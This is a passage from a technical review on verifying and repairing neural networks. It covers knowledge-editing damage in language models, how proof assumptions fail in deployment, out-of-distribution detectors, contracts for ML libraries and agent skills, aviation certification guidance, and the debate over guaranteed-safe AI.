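The improvement extends far beyond the 100 people in the proof, probably because the failures share a cause. Reducing the influence of age on the network's internal values affects the answers for everybody.

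Random inputs can miss failures that a deliberate search would find. After the repair, four programs that search for unfair answers still found, on average, 5% to 16% as many as before. In the worst case, for race in a dataset on income, one program found 74% as many.

Accuracy fell by 2.27 points on average. Fairness of this kind is easy to achieve if accuracy is allowed to fall, since a network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair. In the German credit data, 70% of applicants are good risks. Both repaired networks for that dataset have no measured unfairness and an accuracy of 69.67%, which is about what a network would achieve by labelling every applicant a good risk.

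### Side effects of editing language models

Knowledge editing changes a language model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Researchers usually check whether the answer changed, whether rewordings of the question get the new answer (generalisation), and whether answers to unrelated questions stayed the same (locality). *KLOD* (2026) also evaluates the retention of earlier edits and the model's general capability.

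Evaluations of repair that leave out general capability can miss serious damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in sequence with five pairings of model and method. In three of them, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropped to the level of guessing, even though all the edits had succeeded and the locality tests showed no problem.

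Even a capability test can miss damage. A cautious editing method left the MMLU score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, unchanged to four decimal places. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted its stored answers and measured how strongly it favoured those answers. Across unedited facts, the spread of this preference shrank by 36%. The model had become less able to distinguish passages it should accept from those it should reject.

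The damage from editing depends on the kind and number of edits. In *ManiEdit* (2026), where the edits were longer passages of text, AnyEdit and RECT reduced accuracy on three language tasks to nearly zero after 100 edits, and MOSE did so by 500. However, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026), which introduces MOSE, reports that it preserves general abilities when the edits are short facts and the model is a different one. AlphaEdit kept most abilities intact through 100 medical edits in *Beyond Memorization* (2025), but caused substantial losses in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), where it changed thousands of facts at once.

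Newer methods tolerate more edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the collapse to repeated edits gradually disturbing a few dominant directions in the weight matrices, on which general abilities depend. Protecting these directions preserved much of the models' ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) confines each edit to memory entries for particular short word sequences, much as a controller patch acts only in chosen cells. After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although one task declined more than the rest. These results show that large losses are avoidable, but they do not rule out the kind of damage Anand found, which an average over general tasks would not detect.

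### A wider contract, or a fit to known failures

A provable repair extends the model's contract to the inputs that the proof covers. The repaired model refines the old contract only if everything the old one guaranteed still holds. REASSURE nearly achieves this by leaving outputs unchanged outside a small region. Most repairs also change outputs elsewhere, and the original test score then no longer applies because it was measured on a network with different weights. A new test can restore a statistical guarantee. If 5,000 fresh inputs show no negative flips, the true rate on the distribution that produced them is below 0.06% with 95% confidence.

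On another view, repair mostly fits the failures someone happened to find. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025), a review, argues that conventional methods follow statistical correlations instead of causes and often produce fixes that do not generalise. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) shows how this can happen in a small network that sorts lists of up to six items drawn from five symbols. There are only 19,530 possible inputs, so the researchers could check them all. They retrained the network with extra examples of the kind it got wrong. This corrected all five targeted failures, which were the lists that repeat one symbol six times, but the total number of failures rose, apparently because the extra copies had displaced other examples from the training data.

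When a repaired component does worse on new cases than on the cases used to repair it, the repair is not always the cause. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026) examines language-model agents that repair their own stored routines, called skills. After one round of repair, skills passed 95.6% of the known tests and 90.2% of tests from related but unseen groups, a gap of 5.4 points. Skills that needed no repair already had a gap of 4.6 points. The gap was 7.2 points after three rounds, but skills that need three rounds are probably harder to get right in the first place.

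The experiments suggest that repair also corrects failures outside the repair set when the failures have a common cause and the repair examples expose it, as with a protected attribute or a known type of fog. When the failures have little in common, as with the unusual photographs used to repair SqueezeNet, there is no reason to expect more than the listed corrections. The proof looks the same in both cases, so engineers need a separately collected set of failures to tell them apart.

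Forbidding all new mistakes leaves little room for repair. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) tried to repair a network at Fujitsu that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes without causing new mistakes. They tested 66 settings of a method that searches for better values of a few weights. No setting avoided every new mistake for partly hidden cars, but one did for front and back views, with a small gain in accuracy. When the team ruled out new mistakes on both the training and test data, the search typically corrected one picture or none. When they simulated a shift by making front and back views rare in the training data and common in the repair data, the search corrected even fewer pictures than without the shift.

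## What the proofs assume about deployment and how it is checked

A proof about every input in a set $D$ holds under any distribution, as long as the inputs stay inside $D$. How often they stay inside depends on the deployment distribution, so no proof about the network can establish it.

### The chance of leaving the set

If the property holds everywhere in $D$, a failure requires an input outside $D$, so

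$$\Pr_{p^*}[\text{failure}] = \Pr_{p^*}[x \notin D]\cdot \Pr_{p^*}[\text{failure} \mid x \notin D] \;\le\; \Pr_{p^*}[x \notin D].$$

If 0.1% of training inputs and 5% of deployment inputs fall outside the set the proof covers, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% in training to 5% in deployment, although the network and the proof are unchanged. If the network is right on 90% of the uncovered inputs, its actual failure rate in deployment is 0.5%. The proof doesn't establish that 90% figure, and measuring it requires labelled deployment data.

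This bound depends on the probability of a single event, whereas the total variation distance covers every event. In the earlier example, the mean of each of 784 pixels shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the total variation distance is 0.84. Let $D$ contain all images whose pixels lie within six standard deviations of their training means. The shift raises the chance that an image falls outside $D$ only from 1.5 to 1.8 in a million. But a set this large contains almost every conceivable picture, including pictures of other things, for which the property is false. Engineers have to choose smaller sets to prove anything useful, and inputs fall outside those more often.

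If a program can test whether an input belongs to the set a proof assumes, engineers can measure, without labels, how often deployment inputs fall outside that set. If 500 of 10,000 independent deployment inputs fall outside it, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of about 6.5% on the true rate, at 99% confidence.

When a system acts repeatedly, a single input outside $D$ can invalidate the whole argument. A camera taking ten pictures a second produces 600 in a one-minute approach. If 0.1% of pictures fall outside $D$ independently of one another, 45% of approaches contain at least one. In fog, such pictures would come in long stretches, which would affect fewer approaches but remove the guarantee for most of each affected approach. Depending on how the pictures cluster, the same 0.1% rate could affect anywhere from 0.1% to 60% of approaches.

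### How an assumption fails

A proof's assumptions fail most simply when the network receives an input outside the set the proof covers. For example, the proof of ACAS Xu's property 3 covers other aircraft between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. The network may still behave correctly at 1,900 feet, but someone has to prove or test that separately.

A set can also leave out common natural changes. For example, suppose a set lets each colour value change by at most 2 out of 255. Fog that replaces a tenth of the light with white raises a dark pixel from 50 to 70.5, a change of 20.5, which is about ten times the limit. Raising the limit to 21 would admit the fog, but also every pattern of noise up to that size, and the property may then be false. The verification benchmarks with image generators avoid this problem, but only for pictures that the generator can produce.

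A correct proof may not hold in deployment if its model of the dynamics is wrong. The toy runway proof assumed that wind moves the aircraft by at most 0.75 m per step. If gusts reach 1 m, an aircraft at the edge of the 2 m strip can end the step at $1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25$ m, and a steady wind of that strength can push it out towards 2.5 m.

A specification can omit an important requirement. For example, $|y| \le 2$ does not constrain speed, so an aircraft that rolls off the far end of the runway along the centre line satisfies it. Such omissions are hard to notice in operation because every check derived from the specification passes.

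Finally, engineers may update the weights after the proof, by fine-tuning the network or compressing it for a smaller chip. A proof with a margin still holds after small enough updates. Suppose the right class beats every other by at least 0.3 throughout $D$, and the last layer receives 200 values between 0 and 5. If an update changes each of that layer's weights by at most 0.0001, every score moves by at most $200 \cdot 5 \cdot 0.0001 = 0.1$ and the difference between two scores by at most 0.2, so the answer stays the same. With changes of 0.0002, the difference can move by 0.4, which exceeds the margin, and the engineer has to run the verifier again. Updates to earlier layers can use up the margin faster, because later layers can amplify them.

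### Reusing a finished proof

Repeating thousands of checks is slow, so some verifiers store parts of finished proofs as templates. A template is a box of layer-$k$ outputs for which the remaining layers provably give the right answer. For a new input set, the verifier computes bounds only up to layer $k$. If they lie inside the template, the proof is complete. A template depends only on the layers after $k$, so it stays valid when only earlier weights change. Researchers have also reused templates for networks whose weights were rounded to fewer digits.

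Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined when this saves time. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $\rho$ the share of checks that match a template, and $c$ the cost of building and searching the templates as a fraction of the ordinary running time. If all layers take equally long, the speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + c - \rho\,(L-k)/L}.$$

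For a seven-layer network with a template after the second layer, $c = 0.1$ and 60% of checks matching, the verifier runs 1.5 times as fast as it does without templates. If no checks match, it runs 9% slower.

Both outcomes occurred in the experiments, which used 750,000 checks per network on pictures with a few altered pixels. A fixed policy from earlier work, with templates after layers 2 and 3, ranged from a 1.91-fold speedup to a 14% slowdown. The team's own tool, FastCert, runs 200 sample checks before deciding where, if anywhere, to use templates. It averaged 1.13 times the speed of the fixed policy. For a conventionally trained network on small colour pictures, no check in one of the two test series matched a template.

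A template that covers many checks has to allow both signs for every ReLU unit whose sign is undecided in any of them. Each such unit loosens the bounds, and with too many of them the verifier can no longer prove the template. Networks trained for certification generally shared more proofs, but the amount varied by layer and dataset. An engineer therefore can't count on updating a proof with little computation after changing the network or its input set.

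### Checking the assumption while the system runs

Testing whether an input lies in a box takes two comparisons per variable, or ten for ACAS Xu. The test is exact for the proof about the network, because that proof is about the numbers the network receives. A claim about the real aircraft also has to allow for sensor error. If distance readings can be off by up to 20 feet, only readings between 1,520 and 1,780 feet ensure that the true distance is between 1,500 and 1,800.

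With such a test, the system can hand over to a fallback policy whenever an input leaves $D$. The learned component then never acts outside the set, and for a single decision

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le \Pr[x \notin D]\cdot \Pr[\text{fallback fails} \mid x \notin D].$$

If 5% of inputs fall outside the proof's assumptions and the fallback fails in 1% of those cases, the bound on the failure rate from such inputs drops from 5% to 0.05%. The fallback still needs enough time to act, and it won't have that if a car detects a wet road too late.

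Assumptions about dynamics are also testable if a second sensor measures the state. On the toy runway, wind and camera error together can move the next offset by at most $0.75 + 0.25 = 1$ m from the predicted $0.5\,y$. If the aircraft goes from 1.0 m to 1.6 m, the gap is 1.1 m, so at least one of the two limits is wrong, though the test does not show which. The test can also miss violations, because a strong gust and a large camera error may cancel each other out.

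Goodloe points out that a monitor needs a specification a program can check. A program can check whether an autopilot stays inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map, but not whether a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. Only some of the runway camera's conditions are easy to check. A clock and a light sensor can confirm daylight, but no simple test confirms that a scene resembles the training pictures.

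### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Programs that try to make this judgement are called out-of-distribution detectors. They score each input for unfamiliarity and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Raising an alarm when an input has low probability density under a model of the training data can fail badly in high dimensions. Suppose familiar images have 784 independent pixels, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Almost all of these images lie about 28 units from the uniform grey image in which every pixel is 0. But the density is highest at that grey image, about $e^{392}$ times that of a typical image, so the detector rates it as the most familiar image.

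Trained models make similar mistakes. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, fitted models to small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to photographs of animals and vehicles.

An engineer who knows what shift to look for can use a better score. For the shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in every pixel, a detector that uses the direction of the shift by adding up the pixels ranks a random shifted image above a random familiar one 98% of the time. A detector that measures only the distance from the average image does so 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging a batch of 25 independent images before measuring the distance raises the 56% to 99.9%. However, consecutive camera frames are far from independent,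 and by the time a batch is complete, the system has already acted on the images in it.

In some cases, a detector cannot learn which inputs to reject. Suppose familiar inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$ and unfamiliar ones are uniform on $[0.9, 1.9]$. In the overlap, the best decision depends on the share of unfamiliar inputs in deployment. If the share is 30%, accepting the overlap causes errors on 3% of all inputs, and rejecting it causes errors on 7%. If the share is 70%, these figures are swapped. Training data contain only familiar inputs and look the same in both situations, so no amount of them reveals the better choice. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves general versions of this result and identifies restricted settings in which a detector can learn the task. A detector that uses only inputs also cannot detect a change in the correct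 answers when the inputs stay the same.

In tests, these detectors perform much better when unfamiliar inputs are very different from the training data. In the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the best method that left an ImageNet classifier unchanged ranked unfamiliar pictures correctly about 96% of the time when they differed clearly from the training classes, and about 78% of the time when they were similar.

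Even a good detector can leave a noticeable risk. Suppose it catches 90% of inputs outside the assumed set and raises false alarms on 5% of those inside. If 5% of deployment inputs are outside the set, the detector misses 0.5% of all inputs, and about half its alarms are real. Under training conditions, with only 0.1% outside, it raises about 55 false alarms for every real one. With a higher threshold, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more inputs outside the set.

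### Contracts in software libraries and agents

Programmers already encounter contracts in machine-learning software, mostly when they break them. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) studied questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow about four machine-learning libraries (TensorFlow, Scikit-learn, Keras and PyTorch). They extracted 413 contracts from 1,565 selected posts. The most common kinds limited the value of a single argument or fixed the order of calls, such as fitting a model before using it to make predictions. Violations tended to occur early in model building. They may slow the program or make its results statistically invalid without crashing it.

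A program can check most conditions of this kind as easily as it can check whether a point lies in a box. But these conditions concern the correct use of the library, so a team can satisfy all of them and still deploy the model on the wrong population.

Wong, Barnett and colleagues (2023), in *MLGuard*, propose writing the missing condition into the contract. Their example is a model that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of brain activity. The model will produce an answer even if the electrodes sit in different places, or if the patient is a child and the training data came from adults. One precondition in the sample contract requires incoming data to match the training data in format. This check is exact, and a violation stops the program. Another precondition requires the data to match in distribution. A trained detector of unfamiliar inputs checks this with a confidence threshold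 of 0.95, and a violation only logs a warning. *MLGuard* thus turns the brittle contract from the 2016 agenda into a condition that a program can check, but the check has all the weaknesses of such detectors. Wong and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and left the experiments for later.

A program can often look up what has changed in the surroundings of an agent built on a language model. The skills that such agents store depend on particular web addresses, software versions and settings. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, which extracts a skill's assumptions about the outside world and separates those the skill relies on from incidental mentions. A version number in a comment is incidental, while the same number in an installation command is part of the contract. A monitor that checked every mention raised false alarms in 40% of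 the cases without a relevant change, whereas SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases.

It misses changes more often than it reports false ones. It found 76% of known changes with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. It flagged 14 of 49 real skills. Twelve of these were among the 22 already labelled as outdated, and the other two later turned out to be outdated.

A broken contract also helps with repair, because it identifies the line that has to change.

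| What the language model receives | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Only the information that the skill is outdated | 10% |
| A plain description of the change | 60% |
| The broken contract | 78% |
| Feedback over three rounds | 80% |

The differences between the last three rows are not statistically significant. A repair counts as successful if the new value appears in the skill and the old one is gone, which does not prove that the skill works. Changes to how a program logs in to a service were the hardest to repair, and all three attempts failed.

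*ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies contracts to a single action. When an agent's request to an external tool breaks the tool's format, the method permits only small edits and checks each one before the request can run. Given the same error reports, it produced a request that did the intended task in 93.6% of cases, compared with 91.5% for rewriting the whole request, and used a quarter as much text. A request can meet the format contract without doing what the user wanted. In another comparison, a method that forces the model to follow the format produced the most valid requests (99.0%) but the fewest that did what the user wanted (86.6%).

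### Operating domains in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines assumptions about surroundings at two levels in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The operational domain lists the conditions in which the whole system should work. The operational design domain refines these conditions for the learned component, and developers use it both to select training data and to monitor the data in operation. For the runway camera, the operational domain might specify daytime landings on dry runways, and the operational design domain would add ranges for the sun's angle, the painted line's contrast and the picture's blur.

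The applicant has to show that verification covered all relevant conditions in the domain. Ten parameters with five ranges each make almost ten million combinations. Some of these never occur, such as deep snow at 30 °C, so a useful description also has to state how the parameters depend on one another. Developers of self-driving cars usually build their domains from traffic scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts instead from the parameters and the kinds of data a component can encounter. With either approach, a picture can lie within every listed range and still contain something the description leaves out.

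The 2024 guidance applies only to models whose weights are frozen at approval, so it does not cover later updates, and it excludes reinforcement learning. A proposed new issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comments until August, adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. Binding rules will take longer. EASA published its first proposal for them in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. As of September, it had not responded to the comments, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal still has to adapt the general requirements to each area of aviation. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators that month suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift after deployment, but does not prescribe a method.

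The industry standard for developing and certifying aeronautical systems with machine learning is also unfinished. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing it jointly, under the names ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, the target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The web page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

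### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems in general, including very capable ones. The scheme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model, with certainty or up to a stated probability. In contract terms, the world model is the assumption and the specification is the guarantee.

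The proposal ranks world models by how much trust they deserve. Trained simulators that nobody can inspect rank low. Causal models that human experts have audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still.

Critics doubt that adequate models and specifications can exist for the dangers that matter most. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof about the physical world is only as strong as the model and measurements it starts from. To prove that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful, someone would have to predict what every possible sequence does in a human body, and no model comes close to that. Writing the specification is just as difficult, because "harmful" has no agreed mathematical definition. Checking sequences against a list of forbidden ones is easy, but a dangerous sequence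 missing from the list would pass.

The main reply is that a world model can be inexact as long as the behaviours it allows include the true one. The runway proof, for example, covers every wind up to 0.75 m per step. A narrow task needs a model of only the relevant surroundings, and AI systems can help people write models, specifications and proofs. If measurements contradict the model during operation, a monitor can switch the system to a fallback.

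These replies work best for well-understood machines. A model that allows for more possibilities is more likely to include the true one, but it leaves fewer actions provably safe, and sometimes none. For the DNA machine, allowing for every effect that biology has not excluded could rule out nearly all useful products. The monitor helps only if the contradiction appears before the damage and some fallback is safe even though the model was wrong. A drone that climbs away from an unexpected fan meets both conditions, but they are much harder to meet for a system whose harmful effects appear weeks later or spread through other people's decisions.

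Since 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. The verifier has advanced more than the other two parts in that time, and the leading tools in the verification competitions solve more instances each year. The world models in certified closed loops are still small. In the 2026 comparison of tools for neural controllers, the largest had 12 state variables and equations that engineers had written in advance. The world models that robots learn from camera images cover far richer surroundings, but the safety filters built on them have no formal guarantee that the real world stays within the model's predictions.
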